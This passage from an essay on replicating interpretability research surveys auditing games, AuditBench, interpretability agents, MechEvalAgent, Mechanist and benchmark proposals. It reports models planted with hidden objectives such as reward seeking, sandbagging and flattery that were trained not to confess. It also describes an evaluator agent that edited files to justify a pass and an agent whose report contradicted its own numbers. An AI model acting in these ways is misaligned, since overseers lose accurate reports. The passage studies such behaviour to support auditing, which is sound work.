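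Expectations may explain some of the difference. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked without knowing the rule. The second analyst knew it, drew its curves on plots of the neurons' activity, and looked for patterns that followed them. The analyst worried about overfitting and was not certain that the account was even partly correct. On the other hand, the first account had passed causal scrubbing, so if the second account is right and the first is wrong, that test approved a wrong explanation. (They may also be partly compatible. The analyst later suggested that the network could learn row patterns and fill in the boundaries by interpolation.)

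Knowing the secret rule cannot settle this, because Casper used the rule to label the examples and the network may compute its answers in a different way. The same limit applies to Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a 2026 series of small networks trained on tasks such as counting how many different symbols appear in a list of ten. Solvers know the task and have to find the algorithm. Several people can explain the same checkpoint, so the puzzles could be used to measure agreement, but knowing the task is not enough to confirm that an explanation of the algorithm is right.

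A planted trigger is a clearer target. In a contest that ended in March 2024, entrants looked for trojans, features hidden in an image classifier's training that make it misclassify any picture containing them. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries, each with a different method. When different methods recover the same trigger, the results are closer to independent reports than when several people run the same program.

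### Looking for hidden behaviour

In similar exercises with language models, researchers plant a goal or habit instead of an algorithm. In one by Marks and colleagues (2025), four teams investigated a model without knowing that it had been trained to pursue high scores from its reward system. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the hidden objective, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often such an investigation works. Two teams could also name the same goal and disagree completely about which parts of the model produce it, so finding an objective isn't the same as explaining it.

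Such games are hard to repeat because the players learn the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which one team of investigators had to tell which of ten models were deliberately underperforming. Because there was only one team, the organisers could not estimate detection rates. Several techniques looked promising only after the researchers knew which models were underperforming, and the paper rightly treats those results as weak evidence.

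AuditBench avoids the problem by using AI agents, which can start each run afresh. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses at the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

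The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to investigate, but slightly reduced it on the models most thoroughly trained to keep their secret.

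Different tools sometimes led to the same correct answer. One group of models was biased against AI regulation. In one version, the investigator noticed this bias in only 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone. It noticed the bias in 8 runs with sparse autoencoders, 14 with a model trained to describe activations in words, and 15 with each of two tools that only generated and sampled text.

A shared tool could also produce shared mistakes. One option gave the investigator summaries of conversations between another auditing program and the target model. Investigators with these summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them. In half of the runs with summaries, the investigator used its questions to pursue suspicions taken from them, such as that the model was trying to preserve itself. None of the 14 planted behaviours was self-preservation, and investigators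 without the summaries almost never raised it. The summaries led investigators to the same wrong idea even though they had not copied one another.

AuditBench measures how often an investigator names the right behaviour when it is present, which corresponds to the 0.8 in the invented example. It provides much less information about the 0.3, because wrong guesses are not penalised as long as one of the ten is right. Some "wrong" guesses may also be true, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour in each model without removing the original model's quirks.

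### AI agents that explain circuits

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tests agents on the work that human analysts did in the earlier cases. It uses six published circuits, including those for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 was given the components of each circuit and had to work out what each component does. It could look at attention patterns, patch activations, see which words a component's output favours, and write new prompts to test its ideas. GPT-5 then compared the agent's descriptions with those in the original papers.

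The agent's descriptions often matched the published ones, though seldom perfectly. The agent was given the components, so the matches are only about what each component does. The team also tried a simpler system, in which the same model received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its descriptions in a single step. The agent made an average of about 14 tool calls per component but did not consistently do better than this system.

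Some of the agreement may have come from memory. When the team asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles. The list was close to the one published in 2022, but it included heads 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate-token heads, where the published account does not place them. Mistakes like these could help expose copying, since an analyst who relied on experiments would have no particular reason to repeat them. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task and mostly avoided the original paper's vocabulary, so a reader of its reports would probably not have noticed that it knew the circuit.

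To see how much memory mattered, the team mixed the real experimental results with scrambled ones:

(1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result.

An agent that relied entirely on memory would be equally accurate at every noise level α. This agent's accuracy fell sharply when α exceeded 0.7, so it used the evidence to some extent. Its steady accuracy at lower noise levels could mean that it remembered the answers or that it could still see the pattern.

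An agent may be able to guess a published explanation that it doesn't remember. For a task in which a model tracks which object is in which box, Claude did not appear to recall the published circuit, but it could suggest an algorithm close to the published one. There are few well-studied circuits, and their parts tend to have similar roles, so an agent that has found nothing still has a fair chance of guessing an explanation that matches.

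The published labels were not always a reliable standard for scoring, either. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. In 150 passages of ordinary text, the team found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. That is still a strong tendency, since each token usually has many earlier ones to attend to, and the label may fit the original prompts better than general text. Yet an agent would have been marked correct for repeating the label and might have been marked wrong for describing the head more accurately.

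### Swapping heads

The team proposed a test that needs no human labels. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's behaviour. The test has four steps:

1. Swap the weights that determine where two heads attend, and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change.
2. Restore those weights, swap the ones that determine what the heads write, and measure the change again.
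3. Average the two changes over 40 prompts. This is the distance between the heads.
4. Check whether each head is closer to the heads in its own group than to those in other groups.

The last step gives each head a *silhouette score*. If a is the head's average distance from the rest of its group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group, the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. A head at distance 0.2 from its own group and 0.4 from the nearest other group scores 0.5. A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a negative score means the head seems to belong in another group. The table gives the average over all heads in a circuit.

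| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, on average | Simpler system's groups, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

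The published groups always scored better than random ones, which supports the human accounts whether or not anyone agrees with them. But scores of 0.21 or less show that the groups overlap a good deal. In four of the five circuits, groupings that scored better also tended to be closer to the published ones. The exception was the Pythia circuit, which contains the doubtful previous-token head. That may be a coincidence, or the published groups may be less accurate there.

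The team presents the test as a proof of concept. It checks which heads belong together but not what they do, so an analyst could group the heads correctly and still describe every group wrongly. It can also make unimportant heads look similar, because swapping two heads that barely affect the output changes little, whatever their roles. Self-repair could have the same effect in GPT-2 small, where backup heads may compensate when a swap disables a name mover.

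## How interpretability findings are replicated, and proposals to improve it

Researchers seldom publish a study only to check someone else's interpretability result. They usually check it while working on something new. Moisescu-Pareja's team re-examined the clock and pizza checkpoints because it had a rival theory, and Nainani's team reran the indirect object circuit to see how well it worked on unfamiliar prompts. The paper on induction heads is an exception because it included two outside replications.

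Outsiders need a model's weights to repeat an interpretability experiment on it. Anyone can download GPT-2 small or Li's Othello checkpoints, but Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its Claude models, so outsiders have to test findings about Claude on other models. In 2025, Lindsey reported that Claude models can detect when an experimenter has added a concept to their activations. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes a failed attempt to find this ability in a large open-weight model. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, did find it in an open-weight model, but only as a latent ability that depends on the prompt. They measured small shifts in the logits, whereas the Llama test applied a strict criterion to the model's sampled answers, so the two results may be compatible. Neither result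 shows whether the finding about Claude is right.

Some checks never become papers. Lan and colleagues cite a forum comment in which a researcher reported applying causal scrubbing to the indirect object circuit and recovering only a fraction of the original logit difference. The researcher left open how to interpret the numbers, and someone who reads only the 2022 paper on the circuit will not learn that the question came up.

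### Replication as a job

The forum post *zroe1's Shortform* complained that several well-received AI safety papers were hard to replicate. It described one as "mostly false", with statistics that looked good only because of a very specific evaluation setup, but it didn't name the paper, so readers can't check the complaint. The post estimated that a junior researcher could check in 10 to 25 hours how solid a paper is, and that a small team could cover most of the important papers for about $200,000 a year. One reply pointed out that many papers replicate only in part, and that whether this is a problem depends on what they originally claimed.

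*Principles for meta science and AI safety replications* sets out a plan for such a team. The replicators would write the experiment from scratch, following the paper exactly, and then look for anything odd. Rerunning the original code is easier, but it would reproduce any mistake in that code. If the results differ, the replicators would contact the original researchers, since the replication itself may be at fault. According to the plan, a team with a mandate to find bad papers will report problems even in sound ones. The plan's forecast is that most replications will turn up no more than two very minor issues, which is much milder than zroe1's complaint might suggest.

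According to the plan, nobody had yet systematically reviewed and verified empirical work on AI safety. Neither post gives a figure for how often researchers re-test interpretability findings, or how often the findings hold up. A few frustrating cases aren't enough to estimate either rate, because people are more likely to write about findings that failed to hold up than about findings that did.

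Second Look Research, which zroe1 helped start, ran a replication fellowship in the summer of 2026. According to *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, the fellows ran into incomplete code, settings that didn't match the paper, and work with no public code. Writing up a result could take longer than the engineering. The group now wants to rerun replicated experiments whenever a major new model comes out, at a cost of up to $5,000 each, starting with one part-time undergraduate. According to the post, the main obstacle is weak incentives, since such work rarely leads to a full publication.

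Rerunning an analysis on a new model shows whether the finding carries over to that model, but not whether the original explanation of the old model was correct. Most interpretability methods need access to a model's activations, which rules out many frontier models.

### Running the code behind a paper

Reviewers often judge a paper by its text because they have no time to run the experiments. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a system of AI agents, MechEvalAgent, that runs them. It checks three things:

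1. *Coherence*: whether the plan, code, results and conclusions match.
2. *Reproducibility*: whether the code runs, and whether an agent in a fresh session gets the same results from the plan and code without seeing the report. A separate agent makes the comparison.
3. *Generalisability*: whether the finding holds for another model, new inputs or a related task. The agent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable case.

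The team tried the system on 30 interpretability projects, ten by human researchers and 20 by an AI research agent. Half of the agent's projects tested hypotheses from established papers, and the other half investigated open questions. More than 90 percent of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 percent failed at least one coherence check. Some failures were small, such as a missing software package, but others removed the evidence for a claim. One published project lacked the code for training the probes and for testing resistance to attack, although the paper reported results from both.

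A replication's written conclusion can contradict its measurements. In the research agent's attempt at indirect object identification, the circuit scored −4.2 percent of the full model's logit difference, which means that on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the correct one. The agent's report nevertheless stated that the results strongly supported the hypothesis, so a reader who compared only conclusions would have counted this as a successful replication. Bai and colleagues suspect that such errors come from memory of the published work.

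Three of the researchers who built MechEvalAgent applied the same checklists by hand, one person per project, and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and reported 51 that they had not found. Its results matched theirs on more than 80 percent of checks in each category, while versions that couldn't run the code matched only about 45 percent of the time. The researchers took 2.2 hours per project on average. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for an AI-generated project and about an hour for a human one.

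Bai and colleagues treat the 51 extra failures as problems that people missed. If the human judgements were the standard, 51 of the system's 118 reported failures, or 43 percent, would be false alarms. The true number of false alarms is probably in between. The human judges rated the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own system. The team also counted a check as failed if it failed in any of three runs, which raises the number of reported failures. Some disagreements were about the checklist, such as whether repeated blocks of code are redundant. The system marked them as redundant and the humans did not.

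The evaluator also needs monitoring, because in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a passing result, despite instructions not to. Stricter prompts nearly stopped this.

MechEvalAgent can confirm that an experiment runs, that its numbers match the report, and that the conclusion doesn't contradict them, but not that the explanation is the only one that fits. The first two accounts of group multiplication both rested on real measurements, so both might well have passed its checks.

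### Starting from the claim alone

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name, in which AI agents propose and test explanations of models. The researchers gave the system the main claim of each of 16 recent interpretability papers but withheld the papers and their code, so it had to choose its own data, methods and controls. This is closer to an independent test than a replication that reuses the original code, because a bug in that code can't carry over.

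Three human experts rated the experiments. Mechanist scored 87.2 percent for its use of data, 83.3 percent for design, 92.2 percent for execution and 86.5 percent for analysis. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower on the same claims. Mechanist averaged 67.4 percent on safety topics and 90.3 percent on models that handle both text and images.

These figures measure how well the system ran its experiments, not how many of the original claims held up. A careful experiment that contradicted the original paper could still score highly if the system explained the discrepancy plausibly.

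The system's agreement would also be weaker evidence because it is given the claim, and an analyst who knows the expected answer can look for it. Some claims apparently came with a method too. One steering experiment called for a particular technique, which Mechanist used and Claude Code replaced with another. Mechanist can also consult a database of about 13,000 interpretability studies when it designs experiments. Even with the original paper blocked, related papers might describe what its researchers did. A fully independent analyst would be given only the network and the behaviour to explain.

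### Continuous review and claims that depend on other claims

Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post the material that papers leave out, including failed replications, partial results and criticisms of a single plot. Others could comment, rerun the experiments or finish them. Reviewers would build a public record of their work, as programmers do on GitHub, which might make checking other people's work more rewarding.

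The platform would also host draft guidelines. Someone might propose that every study of a certain type include a certain test, and cite cases where the test exposed a mistake. Others could respond with cases where it misled people. Professional auditors could then adopt the guidelines that held up against these counterexamples. For example, Mahale's rule for deciding which explanations are stable enough to file with a regulator could go through this process.

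Their third idea is to record which experiments or plots each claim depends on, whereas an ordinary citation points to a whole paper. If one of these results later failed, the platform would mark the claims built on it as doubtful and alert people following those claims. Software could estimate how much to lower confidence in each claim, though Lan and colleagues want people to make the final judgement.

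Such a record could, for example, have linked Miller's finding about zero ablation to the earlier evaluations of search methods that it undermined. But someone would have had to enter the link, and people often don't think to write down the assumptions that later cause problems.

Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an invented medical model that labels descriptions of patients as urgent or not. A study claims to have found the components that recognise heart attacks. The auditors obtain the checkpoint and code, inspect the prompts, and reproduce the main plots. They then notice that the study measured only the probability of the word "urgent". Several of the supposedly important components have almost no effect on the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent".

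The following numbers, also invented, show how that can happen.

| | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "urgent" | 20% | 40% |
| Probability of "non-urgent" | 20% | 40% |
| Probability of all other words | 60% | 20% |
| Logit difference | 0 | 0 |

Patching doubles the probability of "urgent" without making it more likely than "non-urgent". A replication that used the original metric would still confirm the finding.

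A checklist could give false assurance, since a study may pass every item and still be wrong, and a hospital may rely on that result without checking further. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should set minimum requirements and be only one part of an evaluation. Passing an audit would justify more confidence in a study but would not certify that it is right. Lan and colleagues also want the guidelines to stay open to revision, partly to answer critics who think the field is too young for standards.

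That reply is reasonable for researchers, who can read the details. It is less convincing for the regulators and companies the proposal is also meant to serve, because they need to decide whether to rely on a system. A checklist would be safer with evidence of how often studies that passed it later turned out to be wrong. The proposal has no such evidence yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform still lacks the active users it needs.

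### A shared benchmark

Another approach is to give everyone the same test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. One track ranks methods for finding circuits, and the other ranks methods for finding where a network represents a chosen variable. Researchers develop their methods on public data and submit the results for scoring on a private test set. For indirect object identification, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data.

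The benchmark also fixes the altered prompts used for patching and the way of measuring faithfulness. In the circuit track,

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty),

where each term is a logit difference and "empty" means that every component has been patched. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit −4 and the proposed circuit 2, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75.

Since any single size threshold would be arbitrary, each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections to all of them. One score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, which measures how well the circuits do the task. The other is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, which measures how far the circuits depart from the full model's behaviour. The two scores can disagree about components such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, because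 leaving them out tends to improve a circuit's performance but makes it a worse description of the model.

Mueller and colleagues found that methods based on attribution, or on learning which connections to keep, did best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search did best at finding variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. The team also trained a network with a known circuit for indirect object identification to count correct and incorrect connections directly.

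A shared benchmark removes much of the disagreement that comes from different metrics and prompts, as proponents of the methods view recommend. But it ranks methods by score, and two methods can get the same score with different circuits. The private test set should reveal whether a method has merely fitted particular names, but it may not reveal a dormant pathway, because patching one can have the expected effect on new names too.

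### Many analysts, one dataset

Researchers in other sciences have measured directly how much conclusions depend on the analyst. In a study published in 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data on football players and referees and asked them whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. The estimates varied this much even though the teams had commented on one another's methods before finishing.

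In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported a larger experiment with brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions about gambles. Seventy teams tested the same nine hypotheses, and no two teams processed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84 percent of teams reported a significant result, and for three others, only about 6 percent did. For the remaining five, between 21 and 37 percent did, so two teams picked at random would often have disagreed. The teams' maps of brain activity were more alike than their final answers, and many teams with similar maps drew opposite conclusions.

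Neither experiment could show which teams were right, because nobody knew the true answer. Explanations of a neural network are easier to check, because anyone can run new interventions on the network and compare the results with what each explanation implies.

### A blind study of one checkpoint

No study of the five behaviours compared so far has had several teams explain the same checkpoint without seeing one another's work. The auditing game with four teams came close, but the teams were looking for a hidden objective rather than a mechanism. A study of mechanisms could work as follows.

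1. *Choose a fresh network.* The organisers train a small transformer on a task that nobody has explained before, so that neither people nor AI agents can recall a published answer. Every team gets the same checkpoint, description of the behaviour and deadline.
2. *Add networks with known mechanisms.* Each team also receives two networks that do another task by different built-in methods. For the task of recognising rearranged lists, one could sort and the other could count duplicates. The organisers don't reveal which is which.
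3. *Seal the accounts.* Before the deadline, each team submits a list of the components that matter, the role of each, the overall algorithm and its confidence in every part. It also lists the software it used and the hypotheses it started with.
4. *Turn each account into predictions.* Each team submits a short program that calculates how an intervention will change the logit difference. The program can't use the network, and a strict size limit stops it from storing a copy of the weights or a large table of results.
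5. *Draw the interventions.* Only after the deadline do the organisers choose new inputs, ablations and patches. They draw half at random and pick the other half where the programs disagree most.

The fourth step is necessary because teams that saw the interventions before submitting their predictions could run them on the checkpoint. Writing the program takes judgement, as it did for the compact proofs, but here each team translates its own account.

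A suitable score compares a program's errors with those of a simple baseline, such as the average effect of similar interventions in a separate sample:

score = 1 − (sum of the program's squared errors) / (sum of the baseline's squared errors).

The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the baseline. Suppose three ablations lower the logit difference by 3, 0 and 1.5, and the baseline predicts a drop of 1.5 each time.

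| | First ablation | Second ablation | Third ablation | Sum of squared errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fall | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | | |
| Baseline | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Team A | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Team B | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 18 | −3 |

Team B correctly picks out two components, one that matters and one that doesn't, but confuses which is which, so it does much worse than a team that claims to know nothing. The organisers should report the two halves of the test separately, because interventions chosen because teams disagree about them are harder than typical ones.

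The organisers could then compare every pair of accounts on components, roles, algorithm and predictions, and check whether teams that agree also predict better. Two accounts that name different algorithms but predict every result equally well would be evidence for the non-uniqueness view. The organisers could also randomly assign half the teams to use a common set of methods. Greater agreement among those teams would support the methods view only if they also predicted better.

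The organisers could use the networks with built-in mechanisms to measure how often analysts report an algorithm that isn't there. A precise estimate would take many teams. If 6 of 20 teams wrongly said that the counting network sorts, the observed error rate would be 30 percent, but that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent. AI agents could cheaply supply hundreds more analyses, but runs of the same model are likely to share mistakes, so the organisers would have to count them separately from the human teams.
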